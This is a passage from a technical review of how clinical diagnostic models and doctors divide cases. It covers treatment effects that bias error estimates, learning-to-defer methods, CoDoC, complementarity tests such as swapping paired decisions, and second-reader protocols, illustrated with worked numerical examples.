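Manski (2026), in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, attacks the habit of giving the status quo this advantage. Manski's target is the comparison of treatments, but two of the objections apply here as well. One is that the theory of hypothesis testing offers no reason to tolerate one kind of mistake much more often than the other. Suppose that wrongly replacing a doctor causes a loss L, wrongly keeping one causes a loss K, and the model is better with probability q. Replacement then has the lower expected loss when

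q > L / (L + K).

A cutoff of 95% is correct if L is 19 times K. The reversed default is correct if wrongly keeping a doctor is 19 times as bad as wrongly replacing one. Feng and colleagues do not argue for either ratio.

Manski also objects that a test doesn't account for how much patients stand to lose. For example, the model might have an 80% chance of catching six more abnormal births per 1,000 couples than a particular doctor and a 20% chance of catching one fewer, with equal false alarms. Replacing the doctor would catch 4.6 more on average, but under the 95% rule the doctor would stay. Manski prefers to compare choices by their maximum regret, the largest loss that could follow from each. Here that is six fewer abnormal births caught per 1,000 couples if the doctor stays, and one fewer if the model takes over.

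Decades of evidence also support putting the burden of proof on the doctors. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reviews the work of the psychologist Paul Meehl, who argued in 1954 that statistical rules predict at least as well as clinicians when both have the same data and the question has only a few possible answers. A meta-analysis from 2000 covered 136 such comparisons. The rules were clearly better in 46% and about equal in 48%, while the clinicians were clearly better in fewer than 6%. Given these results, it would be odd to assume by default that a doctor with 20 cases is better than the model.

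Recht accepts the evidence but thinks the scoring method largely determines the result. If both sides are judged by their average success on one recorded outcome, a rule built to maximise that average will win almost by definition, and anything else a clinician does well doesn't count. This worry is especially serious for the checkups, because the doctors may not have been trying to predict the outcome on which Feng and colleagues scored them.

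### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Xu and colleagues explain that after the risk assessment, couples receive health education and, where needed, treatment, closer supervision during pregnancy or referral to a larger hospital. If this help prevents an abnormal birth, the record contains a warning followed by a healthy baby, which the analysis counts as a false alarm. Feng and colleagues do not discuss this problem.

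Successful treatment could make a doctor's diagnoses look much less accurate than they were. Suppose a doctor sees 1,000 couples, 50 of whom would have an abnormal birth without treatment. The doctor flags 20 of those 50 and 180 of the other 950, for a true positive rate of 40% and a false positive rate of 19%. Treatment then prevents half of the 20 abnormal births. The record now contains 40 abnormal births, of which the doctor flagged 10, and 960 normal births, of which the doctor flagged 190. The measured rates are therefore 25% and 20%, close to those of the real 584 doctors, and the test might well replace this doctor's diagnoses with the model's.

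The model's measured rates also get worse when it flags couples whom treatment helped, but the effect is smaller because only some of its flags coincide with the doctor's. The model also learned from outcomes that followed treatment, so if treatment usually works for a condition, the model will rate couples with that condition as low risk. Once the model takes over, those couples will no longer be flagged and may not get the treatment.

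Nobody knows how large this effect is. Checkups would probably prevent far fewer than half of the flagged cases, since they can do nothing about many causes of abnormal births. Xu and colleagues cite two Chinese studies in which older mothers who received care before and during pregnancy had fewer premature deliveries and fewer babies with low birth weight, but they say more studies are needed to establish how much preconception care contributes.

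The programme's guidance suggests that a warning was often meant to prompt action. *China’s community-based strategy of universal preconception care in rural areas* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) describes the risk classification used in data from 2010 to 2012. It sorted risk factors by what couples and doctors could do about them, rather than by the probability of an abnormal birth. Class A covered avoidable risks such as smoking, class B covered conditions that respond to treatment before conception, and so on up to class X, for which doctors advised against pregnancy.

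A doctor who thought in these terms might flag a couple because the husband smoked and could stop. In the data that Feng and colleagues used, couples whom doctors flagged only because of the husband had abnormal births 5.0% of the time, slightly less than the average couple. Those flags were worthless as predictions but may have been good advice. Class X couples who took the advice to use contraception would not appear in the data, so their doctors got no credit for the most serious warnings.

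There is some evidence on the other side. Zhou and colleagues found at least one risk factor in 68% of couples, while the doctors in the later data flagged only 24%. The doctors cannot have been flagging every couple with a listed risk factor, and some were probably trying to pick out the couples in most danger.

This problem is a better reason to keep the doctors by default than statistical convention is. Replacing a doctor could sacrifice a benefit that the records cannot show, which makes L larger than it looks, though not necessarily 19 times K. The same problem also casts doubt on the 269 replacements that passed the test, because a longer record makes the estimate of a doctor's rates more precise without removing the bias.

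### Later couples and real clinics

Feng and colleagues split the cases at random rather than by date, so the held-out couples came from the same two years and the same doctors as the couples in the training data. A health service would use the model on later couples, who may differ. For instance, China allowed all couples to have a second child from January 2016, just after these data end, which probably changed the mix of ages and pregnancy histories at the clinics. Training the model on data from 2014 and testing it on data from 2015 would have given some idea of how well it works on later couples.

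No clinic has tried the protocol on patients either. Feng and colleagues recalculated who would have received a warning in old cases, so they could not tell whether more babies would have been born healthy. The protocol also wouldn't save the clinics much work, because staff would still have to examine and test every couple to supply the 168 pieces of information in the data.

### Replacing cases instead of doctors

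Replacing all of a doctor's diagnoses with the model's also replaces the ones the doctor gets right. In an appendix, Feng and colleagues tried to avoid this by choosing individual cases instead. They trained one program to predict whether a doctor's diagnosis would be wrong, and another to predict whether the doctor would flag the couple. A case went to the diagnostic model if the predicted chance of an error was above a cutoff.

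The cutoff depended on which error the doctor was likely to make. If a doctor seemed to regard a miss as worse than a false alarm, the cutoff was lower for couples the doctor would probably clear, because a mistake there would be a miss. Feng and colleagues inferred how each doctor weighed the two errors from the slope of the model's curve at the point chosen to replace that doctor. A second version of the rule used the doctor's actual diagnosis instead of a predicted one, so it could only work after the doctor had assessed the couple.

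Neither version did noticeably better than replacing whole doctors when the same share of cases went to the model. This is probably because most of the errors in these data are false alarms. Per 1,000 couples, the doctors raised 196 false alarms and missed 40 abnormal births, so a program trained to predict their errors will mainly learn which couples they tend to flag. The program also has only the recorded features, which cannot show when a doctor knew something more about the couple.

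## How should the cases for the model be chosen?

In the Chinese checkups, choosing individual cases for the model worked no better than replacing all of certain doctors' diagnoses. Choosing cases is more promising for medical images, because a model and a doctor often make mistakes on different images, and the image can help predict which of them is likely to be wrong. The methods for making that prediction range from a simple cutoff on the model's confidence to programs that use past decisions to learn which cases doctors tend to get wrong.

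### A cutoff on the model's confidence

The oldest rule lets the model decline to answer. Chow, who worked on machines that recognise printed characters, analysed this "reject option" in papers of 1957 and 1970. As Mozannar and Sontag (2020) explain in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, the usual version sets a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer and a fixed penalty c for every case the model declines. The model should answer only when it is at least 1 − c confident. If c is 0.05, it clears patients whose risk is below 5%, flags those above 95% and declines to answer for everyone in between.

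The two thresholds do not have to be symmetrical. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) searched for the pair that gave the best results, and the Danish simulation also used two separate cutoffs on the model's score. Another variant fixes the share of cases passed to doctors instead of the penalty for passing on each case, which suits a clinic that knows how many images its doctors can read.

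A confidence cutoff requires no data about the doctors, so it is easy to add to an existing model. But Madras and colleagues proved that the reject option is equivalent to assuming that whoever receives the passed cases has the same expected loss on every one of them, whereas real doctors find some cases much harder than others.

### Comparing the model with the doctor

A better rule asks who is more likely to be right about this particular case. If all errors are equally bad, the best possible rule is to defer when

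P(doctor is right, given x) > the highest class probability, given x,

where x is everything the model can see about the case. Mozannar and Sontag prove this, and the reasoning is short. If the model decides, its best choice is the most probable class, and it is right with that class's probability. If the doctor decides, the chance of a correct answer is the left-hand side. The rule picks the larger of the two.

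Suppose the model is 80% sure that a mole is harmless. If doctors are right about 90% of moles like this one, the case should go to a doctor. If they are right about only 70%, the model should diagnose it, even though a cautious confidence cutoff would send it to a doctor. Madras and colleagues give the example of melanomas without pigment, which a model may be bad at recognising, but deferring to a doctor who is worse at it would not help.

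### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

Suppose again that a miss costs 20 and a false alarm costs 1, and that the doctor has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 90%. For a patient with risk p, the expected costs are:

- 20p if the model clears the patient;
- 1 − p if the model flags the patient;
- 0.15 × 20p + 0.10 × (1 − p), or 0.1 + 2.9p, if the doctor decides.

At a risk of 3%, the model's better option is to clear the patient, which has an expected loss of 0.60. The doctor's expected loss is 0.19, so the model should defer. At a risk of 0.2%, the expected loss is 0.04 for clearing the patient and 0.11 for the doctor, so the model should decide. The doctor does worse because almost everyone at this risk is healthy, and the doctor would raise a false alarm for one in ten of them.

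Choosing by raw confidence would have given the wrong answer for the patient with a 3% risk. The model gives a 97% probability that this patient is healthy, while the doctor is right about 90% of such patients, so a rule that counts misses and false alarms equally would leave the case with the model. At a risk of 30%, the model should flag the patient itself, even though its confidence is only 70%. Flagging has an expected loss of 0.70, compared with 0.97 for asking the doctor, because the doctor would wrongly clear 15% of the ill patients in this group. The decision changes where two options have the same expected loss, so the model clears patients below a risk of about 0.6%, flags those above about 23%, and defers the rest. If misses and false alarms counted equally, it would have deferred patients with risks between about 11% and 86%.

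These figures assume that the doctor's sensitivity and specificity are the same at every level of risk, which is unlikely. The healthy patients whom a model scores lowest probably look healthy to a doctor too. If the doctor's specificity were 97% among patients with a risk of 0.2%, the doctor's cost would drop to 0.036 and those cases should go to the doctor after all. But ill patients with low scores may have disease that is hard for anyone to see. At a risk of 1%, the doctor's cost is lower than the model's only if the doctor catches at least half of the ill patients in that group.

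A doctor's rates may also depend on the deferral rule. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays. About 3% of the training images showed a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. When the methods deferred 10% of all images, they deferred between 38% and 48% of those with a pneumothorax. Sending ill patients to doctors is not a fault, but doctors then see a very different mix of images from before.

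Pesenti and colleagues tested whether the mix of deferred cases affects accuracy by asking 226 people to sort 150 deferred images of galaxies into smooth and not smooth. People who received mostly smooth galaxies were less accurate on those than people who received a balanced set, and the same was true for galaxies that were not smooth. The most likely explanation is that people expected a more even mix and began to doubt their correct answers, though this comes only from exploratory analysis. The task required no expertise, and radiologists are used to long runs of normal images, so the size of the effect may be different for them. Still, the result casts doubt on calculations that assume doctors are as accurate on deferred cases as they are in ordinary practice.

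### When doctors' time is limited

So far the rule defers whenever the doctor is better, even slightly. If there are not enough doctors for all of those cases, the service should rank the cases by how much a doctor's reading would reduce the expected cost. The per-patient costs below show the difference this makes for the 1,000 invented patients from the start of this reference, with the same doctor as above.

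| Model's probability | Patients | Cost if the model decides | Cost if the doctor decides | Saving from the doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 50 | 0.60 (flag) | 1.26 | −0.66 |
| 10% | 200 | 0.90 (flag) | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| 2% | 250 | 0.40 (clear) | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 1% | 500 | 0.20 (clear) | 0.13 | 0.07 |

The total cost is 410 with the model alone and 245 with the doctor alone. With unlimited time, the doctor would read every group except the first, for a total of 212. If the doctor can read only 450 images, ranking by savings gives the doctor the 10% and 2% groups, and the total is about 248, nearly the same as when the doctor reads everything. Ranking by the model's lack of confidence would use the first 50 readings on the 40% group, where the doctor's readings raise the cost, and the total would be about 293.

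Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, treat the general version of this problem, in which a hospital can also spend more than one reading on a case. Let g(x) be the expected loss if the model decides case x, and f(x, k) the expected loss if k doctors read it. The hospital wants to divide the cases so as to minimise

the sum of g(x) over the model's cases + the sum of f(x, k) over the doctors' cases,

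without exceeding its total number of readings. This is hard to solve exactly, so they use a shortcut that gives every remaining case the same number of readings. If the hospital can afford c readings per case on average and the model takes a share α of the cases, each of the others gets c/(1 − α). For each case, the hospital calculates

f(x, c/(1 − α)) − g(x),

and the model takes the cases where this difference is largest. The hospital then repeats the calculation for other values of α and keeps the best.

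Raghu and colleagues tested this on photographs of the retina, which doctors and a model had to sort by whether diabetic retinopathy was serious enough for referral. Several doctors graded each photograph separately, and doctors later set the reference standard through discussion. The team used two additional networks, one to predict the model's errors and one to predict the doctors' errors. To train the second, they used disagreement among doctors as a sign that a photograph was hard.

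Doctors were wrong on about 5.5% of photographs and the model on about 4%. The best division of cases between them lowered the error rate to about 3.5%. Part of the improvement came from the roughly 5% of photographs on which doctors were less likely to err than the model. The rest came from using the doctor readings saved by automation to get extra opinions on the remaining photographs, since a majority vote of several doctors is more reliable than one doctor's grade. The team seems to have chosen the best value of α on the same photographs it used for scoring, so 3.5% is probably a little too low. Ranking the photographs by the true error rates instead of the predicted ones reduced errors much more, which suggests that better predictions of who will err could help more than a slightly better diagnostic model.

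Raghu and colleagues also considered a hospital that regards a machine's errors as much worse than a doctor's. When they ranked the photographs by the model's own uncertainty, the model made no errors on the safest 35%, and using the two error predictors raised this to 44%. If the true error rate on such cases were zero, the hospital could automate them however heavily it weighed the machine's errors. But the data can't establish that the rate is zero, because the error-free set was defined to end just before the model's first mistake. Even a fresh sample of 500 photographs without a mistake would be compatible with an error rate of 0.6%.

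### Training a program to defer

The rules above need an estimate of how likely a doctor is to be right about each case. "Learning to defer", a term from Madras and colleagues, means training a program on past cases to decide which ones to defer to a doctor. Each training case includes the information available to the model, the true diagnosis and a doctor's decision. Training penalizes the program for the model's errors on cases it keeps and for the doctor's errors on cases it defers. The program therefore learns to keep cases that doctors get wrong and to defer those that the model gets wrong.

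Real decisions were hard to obtain, so Madras and colleagues simulated them. In one experiment, the task was to predict from insurance records whether patients had other serious illnesses. The simulated decision maker was given each patient's main condition, which the model was not, but they reversed 30% of its answers for men. Although the decision maker was less accurate overall than the model, combining the two gave the best results, with the program deferring to the decision maker on more of the women and fewer of the men. A confidence cutoff could not do this because it could not account for the decision maker's unreliability about men.

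Training the diagnostic model and the deferral rule together, as in this experiment, is called one-stage training. It allows the model to be less accurate on cases that doctors handle well in order to be more accurate on the others. This matters most when the model is small or there are few training data. Mozannar and Sontag tested one-stage training on small photographs of ten kinds of object, with a simulated expert who recognised five kinds perfectly and guessed at the rest. With 2,000 training images, their method was right 70% of the time. The figure was 62% when they trained one network on the objects and another on the expert's errors, then compared the two networks' confidence.

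Their method treats "defer" as one more possible diagnosis. On every training case, the network earns credit for the probability it puts on the true diagnosis. If the doctor was right about that case, it also earns credit for the probability it puts on "defer". In symbols, the loss for a single case is

−log(probability on the true diagnosis) − [1 if the doctor was right, otherwise 0] × log(probability on "defer").

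For patients who have a 30% chance of disease and whom doctors diagnose correctly 90% of the time, the loss is lowest when the network's outputs are about 37% for healthy, 16% for ill and 47% for "defer". These outputs are proportional to 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9, the probabilities that the patient is healthy, that the patient is ill and that the doctor is correct. "Defer" has the largest output, so the case goes to a doctor, as the optimal rule requires.

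With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, minimising this loss leads to the optimal rule for equal costs. An adaptation of the earlier method from Madras and colleagues lacks this guarantee, and in the photograph experiments the model trained with it never deferred. However, *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) points out that when the networks under consideration are limited, training with the newer loss may fail to find a perfect division of the work even if those networks could achieve one.

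In two-stage training, the diagnostic model stays fixed and only the deferral rule, or router, is trained. The model therefore can't specialise, but a hospital that has bought an approved program usually can't retrain it anyway. The diagnostic model can also be replaced later without starting over, although the router would need new data on the new model's errors.

Either way, the program needs doctors' decisions on cases with a known diagnosis to learn where doctors fail. Many large collections of medical images include diagnoses but not individual doctors' decisions. Mozannar and Sontag suggest training a predictor of human errors on the cases that have both, and using it to fill in the rest. They tried this with 5,000 photographs that people had labelled and 50,000 that they had not. The resulting system was right 96.3% of the time, compared with 95.2% for the people and 95.1% for the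 separately trained networks. But it deferred almost half of the photographs to people, so the small gain in accuracy did not come with a large saving in work.

How well the program estimates its own uncertainty also affects how many patients it has to defer. *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* (Liu, Gallego and Barbieri, 2022) added an estimate of diagnostic uncertainty to the learning-to-defer method. For pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), the new version deferred 36% of patients and the standard one 69%, at the same F1 score, a measure that combines sensitivity with the share of flagged patients who have the condition.

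Information that only the doctor has can limit how well a router chooses cases, however much data the router is trained on. Suppose the model correctly diagnoses 85% of a certain kind of X-ray. Half of these patients tell the doctor something decisive, and the doctor correctly diagnoses 99% of them but only 65% of the others. The doctor's average is 82%, so the best router that sees only the X-ray leaves all of these cases to the model. A router that was also given a list of the patients who told the doctor something decisive could send them to the doctor and reach 92%. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that such a loss is unavoidable whenever the hidden information changes whether the doctor or the model is better. They also note that if a router could predict a doctor's judgement in full detail, there would be little reason to ask the doctor.

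### CoDoC and its successors

CoDoC (Complementarity-driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow) was an early large-scale test of these ideas with real clinicians' decisions. In *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) designed it as an addition to a fixed diagnostic model. Its only input is the model's score, not the image, so a hospital can use it with a commercial program whose inner workings are secret.

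CoDoC learns from past cases, each with the model's score, the true diagnosis and the clinicians' decision. From these it estimates how often the clinicians and the model are right at each score, separately for ill and healthy patients. It combines the estimates for the two groups using a weight that the hospital chooses, depending on whether it cares more about sensitivity or specificity, and defers to the clinicians at the scores where their combined estimate is higher. This only partly drops the assumption that a doctor's rates are constant, since two very different images with the same score are still handled the same way.

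A set of a few thousand screening images may contain only a few dozen cancers, so the raw error rates fluctuate from one score to the next, and CoDoC smooths them. In the team's comparison with a direct search for the best two thresholds, CoDoC gave almost the same results on large datasets and better results on the small one.

The test set for British breast screening included 25,856 women, of whom 414 had a confirmed cancer within 39 months. When CoDoC did not use the model's result for a mammogram, it sent the mammogram to the usual two readers. Tuned for fewer false alarms, it had a sensitivity of 68.3% and a specificity of 96.9%, against 67.6% and 96.1% for double reading alone. The average number of readings per woman fell from 2.1 to 0.7. The abstract gives a 25% reduction in false positives, but these specificities imply a reduction of about 20%. CoDoC also improved on the sensitivity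 or specificity of each individual reader in the test set, including readers whose decisions were not in its training data, so it does not seem to need separate training for each doctor.

CoDoC's results were more dramatic on an American dataset, but they are based on much less evidence. It raised specificity from the radiologists' 84.5% to 90.9% while catching the same 96.7% of cancers, and halved the number of readings. The test set contained only about 30 women with cancer, so one more missed cancer would have lowered sensitivity by about three percentage points.

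The tuberculosis results show when deferral does not help. Dvijotham and colleagues applied CoDoC to five commercial programs that read chest X-rays from screening centres in Dhaka to decide who should have a laboratory test. For three of the programs, CoDoC raised specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points without a meaningful loss of sensitivity, and a radiologist had to read roughly one X-ray in three or four. It did not improve on the two best programs, and it barely did so even when the team allowed up to ten separate ranges of scores for deferral and trained the rule on the test data itself. The radiologists were not better than these programs at any score where deferral could have helped. A rule based on the X-rays themselves, rather than only on the programs' scores, might still have found cases worth deferring.

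A hospital could run the same check on its own records before buying a deferral system. The check would cost very little, but it would not replace a trial. All of the CoDoC results come from old cases, and Google DeepMind (2023), whose researchers helped develop CoDoC, described the medical setting as hypothetical.

Later work has applied the idea to other diseases. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* used a decision model to divide scans between radiologists and a program that grades scarring of the liver. The radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis, the most severe stage, and the program at recognising early scarring. Dividing the scans this way reduced the number that needed a radiologist by 74% to 92%.

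### Adding a third option for chest X-rays

*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) lets the router choose among three options: the model decides, a radiologist decides alone, or a radiologist decides after seeing the model's output. The third option makes sense if the output helps radiologists with some findings and misleads them on others. The retinal study and CoDoC had already used real doctors' decisions to choose cases, so Sun and colleagues' claim to be the first to test learning to defer on real medical images with human readings is too strong. However, few studies have data on the same images with and without the model's help.

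The data came from Collab-CXR, a public collection of 324 chest X-rays that radiologists assessed under both conditions. The study used 14 findings, such as an enlarged heart or a fracture. Different radiologists had read different X-rays, so Sun and colleagues pooled their answers into one artificial reader for each condition. Deferring to this reader means consulting a small panel. A hospital would normally ask one radiologist, who would probably be less accurate.

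| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Radiologists unaided | 91.9% |
| Model alone | 92.0% |
| Radiologists who see the model's output | 92.3% |
| Router with two options (model or unaided radiologists) | 92.0% |
| Router with all three options | 97.5% |

The two-option router, which is classic learning to defer, did no better than the model alone. The three-option router removed more than two thirds of the errors while passing 38.2% of the decisions to radiologists. Simple routers did best. A more elaborate one, trained with a loss that has theoretical guarantees like those described above, reached only 94.4%, perhaps because the guarantees require far more data than 324 X-rays.

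Surprisingly, a router reached 97.5% accuracy when given only the name of the finding. Because such a router cannot tell one X-ray from another, it can only pick one of the three readers for each of the 14 findings and use that reader every time. Its accuracy therefore can't be higher than the average accuracy of the best reader for each finding.

The overall accuracies allow a rough check of whether that average could be 97.5%. The three readers' error rates are 8.1%, 8.0% and 7.7%, a total of 23.8%. If the best reader for each finding has an average error rate of 2.5%, the other two must average about 10.7%, more than four times as much. This is arithmetically possible if, for example, the model is excellent at half of the findings and poor at the rest, the unaided radiologists show the opposite pattern, and the aided ones are in the middle.

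But in that case, the router with two options should have done just as well, because adding aided radiologists as a third option doesn't help on findings where they rank between the other two. They do seem to rank in the middle for most findings. In two datasets that Sun and colleagues simulated to resemble Collab-CXR, the aided reader fell between the other two on all but 7% to 14% of findings, which would be one or two out of 14. To raise the average from 92.0% to 97.5% through two findings alone, the aided radiologists would have to beat both alternatives by about 38 percentage points on each.

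Sun and colleagues suspect that the router with two options overfitted, meaning that it learned accidental patterns in a small dataset. This seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because choosing between two readers for each finding takes less learning than choosing among three. The router with three options also did better on the simulated datasets, but those results do not settle the question, because no radiologist in them saw a model's output.

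The check is a good reason not to plan a service around the 97.5% figure yet, but it does not prove the figure wrong, because it relies on averages and on a resemblance between simulated and real data. Collab-CXR is public, so another team could settle the question by calculating the three readers' accuracy on each of the 14 findings.

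## Can doctors and a model together do better than the model alone?

In the Chinese checkups, no mix of doctors and model did better than the model's own ROC curve. The only reason for a health service with results like these to leave any diagnoses to doctors would be complementarity, meaning that doctors and model together do better than either alone.

Doctors and a model can do better together than the model alone only if the doctors' decisions contain information about the patient that the model's output lacks, and the protocol can use that information. Doctors may know something the model wasn't given, or they may look at the same images and make different mistakes. If they only repeat the model's mistakes and add random ones of their own, no rule for combining their decisions with the model's output will help.

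A doctor can have useful information and still be far less accurate than the model. *Auditing for Human Expertise*, by Alur, Laine and colleagues, shows this with a formula. For example, suppose a blood test raises or lowers a patient's severity score by 10 points, and something the patient tells the doctor raises or lowers it by 1. The model has only the blood test, so it is always off by 1. The doctor has both but counts each as one point up or down, so a patient whose true score is 11 gets a 2, and the doctor is always off by 9. Anyone who has the blood test and the doctor's score can remove the point the doctor counted for the test, work out what the patient said, and get the true score exactly.

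### Swapping the doctor's decisions

Hospital records don't contain what the patient said, so nobody can look for such information directly. Alur and colleagues look for its effects, by comparing patients whose recorded features are identical. A model has to give two such patients the same risk. If doctors treat them differently, and are right more often than luck would explain, they must know something that the record leaves out. The test has four steps:

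1. Pair up patients whose features are identical, or as close to identical as possible.
2. Toss a coin for each pair, and on heads swap the doctor's two decisions.
3. Count the errors in the shuffled record.
4. Repeat many times. The p-value is the share of shuffled records that fit the outcomes at least as well as the real one.

Suppose a hospital has eight such pairs of emergency patients. In three pairs the doctor admitted both patients, so a swap changes nothing. In the other five the doctor admitted one patient and sent the other home, and only the admitted patient needed hospital care. Swapping any of these five pairs turns two correct decisions into two errors. A shuffled record therefore does as well as the real one only if the coin flips leave all five pairs unswapped, which has a probability of 1/32, or about 3%. (Alur and colleagues break ties at random, which would halve this.)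 If the doctor had chosen wrongly in one of the five pairs, a shuffled record would do at least as well with a probability of 6/32, or about 19%, and the evidence would be weak.

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 people who came to three American emergency departments with bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors had to decide whom to admit. The team compared their decisions with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard risk score calculated from nine features such as pulse and haemoglobin. They counted a patient as needing admission if the patient had an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to return within 30 days. By this definition, 42% needed admission.

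| Who is admitted | Share admitted | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients the doctors chose | 86% | 99% | 24% | 55% |
| Score above 0 | 88% | 99% | 19% | 53% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 98% | 33% | 60% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 97% | 43% | 66% |

Alur and colleagues call the score arguably better than the doctors. It is more accurate, but none of these cutoffs improves on the doctors without making one kind of error more often. Per 1,000 patients, admitting those with a score above 2 would avoid about 110 unnecessary admissions but send home roughly eight more people who needed care.

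The swap test gave a much clearer result. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values on all nine features, a swap would have added errors in 42 pairs and removed errors in two. A split this uneven would almost never happen by chance.

But part of the split may come from how the team defined the outcome. Patients in hospital are more likely to have an urgent procedure than equally ill patients at home. If two people had the same bleeding and the one at home recovered without treatment, the doctor's choice would be recorded as a good one. Alur and colleagues respond that they counted patients who had to come back, and that a specialist, not the emergency doctor, usually decided on procedures. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, and they acknowledge that their method ignores any effect of the emergency doctor's decision on the outcome.

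The result also applies only to those nine features. For example, the score does not include whether a patient takes blood thinners, which make bleeding worse. If the doctors' advantage came from knowing this, a hospital could add it to a model and the advantage would disappear. The test does not measure how much the extra information helps, either. In 956 of the 1,000 pairs, a swap would not have changed the number of errors.

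With 168 features, as in the Chinese checkups, hardly any two couples would match. A hospital could instead pair patients who have the same model score. A positive result would then mean that the doctors add information that this particular model's score lacks, perhaps only because the model makes poor use of the record.

### Why the checkups showed no such gain

In a simulation by Feng and colleagues, using their Bayesian rule to choose which doctors to replace with the model did produce a combined result above the model's ROC curve. They divided 600,000 simulated patients equally among 2,000 doctors. Each patient's log-odds of disease, ln(p/(1 − p)), were the sum of three independent features, but the model had only two of them. The third accounted for almost half of the variation in the log-odds. All the doctors had all three features, but only 750 weighed them correctly. The other 1,250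 read one of the model's two features backwards, taking a sign of illness for a sign of health.

A protocol that replaces some doctors entirely produces an average of the remaining doctors' points and the points for the model's thresholds. That average can rise above the concave curve only if some of the remaining doctors are far enough above it to offset the other points. The 750 well-informed doctors are far enough above it, but in the checkups only seven doctors were clearly above the curve, and the separate thresholds pulled the average down further.

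The simulation is generous, partly because the weak doctors are easy to tell from the good ones. Their estimates are almost unrelated to the truth, with a correlation of about 0.07 with the real log-odds. Half of the invented patients are also ill, so a doctor's 300 cases include about 150 ill patients, compared with about 15 at the rate of abnormal births in the checkups.

Replacing the weak doctors also discards useful information, because all 1,250 of them use the hidden feature correctly. A model that took their decisions as an extra input could allow for the feature they misread and learn something about the hidden one, as with the doctor who scored severity crudely. The checkup results therefore show only that the 269 replaced doctors, on their own, did worse than the model. These doctors may still have known something the model didn't, though perhaps not much, since choosing single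 cases with the help of the doctor's actual diagnosis brought no clear gain either.

Doctors could also choose which cases to hand over. Feng and colleagues use another simulation to show that this works only if doctors know which cases they judge poorly. The simulated doctor uses private information to judge risk correctly when a certain feature is positive, and guesses when it is negative. If the doctor hands over exactly the cases they would have guessed, the result is better than replacing all or none of their diagnoses. If they also hand over some cases they understand, that advantage disappears. A doctor who keeps the guesses and hands over the rest ends up with more missed cases and more false alarms than if they had never used the model.

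### How much of the model's evidence the doctor already has

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) defines informational overlap as the share of the model's evidence that the doctor already has. When there is no overlap, combining the two can help a lot. The paper's example is a disease that affects one person in 1,000. The doctor and the model each catch 70% of the ill and wrongly flag 1% of the healthy. A flag from either one, considered by itself, means a 6.5% chance of disease, which may be too low to justify treatment. If their errors are independent, flags from both mean an 83% chance. If the model only repeated the doctor's evidence, its flag would leave the chance at 6.5%.

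Overlap does more damage when doctors fail to allow for it. Amin and colleagues consider a doctor who sees the model's output and treats it as an independent opinion, an error that economists call correlation neglect. Any evidence that both of them have then counts twice. Write τ0 for the precision (one over the variance) of what everyone knows beforehand, τH for that of the doctor's evidence, τA for that of the model's, and λ for the overlap. The expected squared errors are

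- 1/(τ0 + τH) for the doctor alone;
- 1/(τ0 + τA) for the model alone;
- 1/T + 2λτA/T², where T = τ0 + τH + τA, for the doctor who counts shared evidence twice.

The table applies these formulas to a doctor who has ten equally good pieces of evidence about how severe an illness is. The expected error would be 1 with no evidence, and it is 0.50 for the doctor alone. The doctor already has two thirds of the model's evidence.

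| Model's pieces of evidence | Shared with the doctor | Model alone | Doctor who double counts | Doctor who combines correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 0.63 | 0.503 | 0.48 |
| 9 | 6 | 0.53 | 0.488 | 0.46 |
| 12 | 8 | 0.45 | 0.469 | 0.44 |

The double-counting doctor does slightly worse with the weakest model than with no model. With nine pieces of evidence, the doctor and model together are the best choice. With twelve, the model does better alone than with this doctor, although a doctor who combined the evidence correctly would still improve on it. If the overlap were below one half, even a very weak model would help the double-counting doctor. If it were above three quarters in this example, the two together would never beat both the doctor alone and the model alone.

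Amin and colleagues expect the overlap to stay roughly constant within a field as models improve. They reason that a better model draws more evidence from the same sources, so it picks up what doctors know and what they don't in steady proportions. If so, each field would move down the table over time. They conclude that automation is eventually unavoidable unless doctors learn to use the model's output better.

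That conclusion seems too strong. In Amin and colleagues' own setup, a model cannot extract more evidence than its sources contain. If the sources in the example held only nine pieces, even the best possible model would do better with the doctor than without. They also assume that the overlap is constant, and leave measuring it to future work. A model that learned from doctors' notes might first pick up what doctors already know. They recognise that the overlap could change if a model began interviewing patients, because it would gain evidence that only doctors had before.

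### A second doctor for disagreements

Doctors cannot double count the model's evidence if they never see its output, as in the protocol studied in *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026). A doctor and a model judge each case independently. If they agree, their answer is final, and if they disagree, a second doctor decides. This protocol resembles double reading with a model in place of one reader.

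Suppose each doctor is right with probability pH and the model with probability pM, and their errors are independent. The tree gets a case right if the first doctor and the model are both right, or if only one of them is and the second doctor agrees with that one. Its accuracy is

pH × pM + pH × (1 − pM) × pH + (1 − pH) × pM × pH.

If doctors are right 80% of the time and the model is right 85% of the time, the tree is right 91.2% of the time (0.680 + 0.096 + 0.136). A majority vote of three such doctors would be right 89.6% of the time. The tree needs an average of 1.29 doctors per case, compared with 2.32 for the vote if the third doctor votes only when the first two disagree.

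The tree overrides the model only when both doctors contradict it. In this example, they correctly contradict it in 9.6% of all cases and wrongly in 3.4%, which accounts for the gain of 6.2 percentage points over the model.

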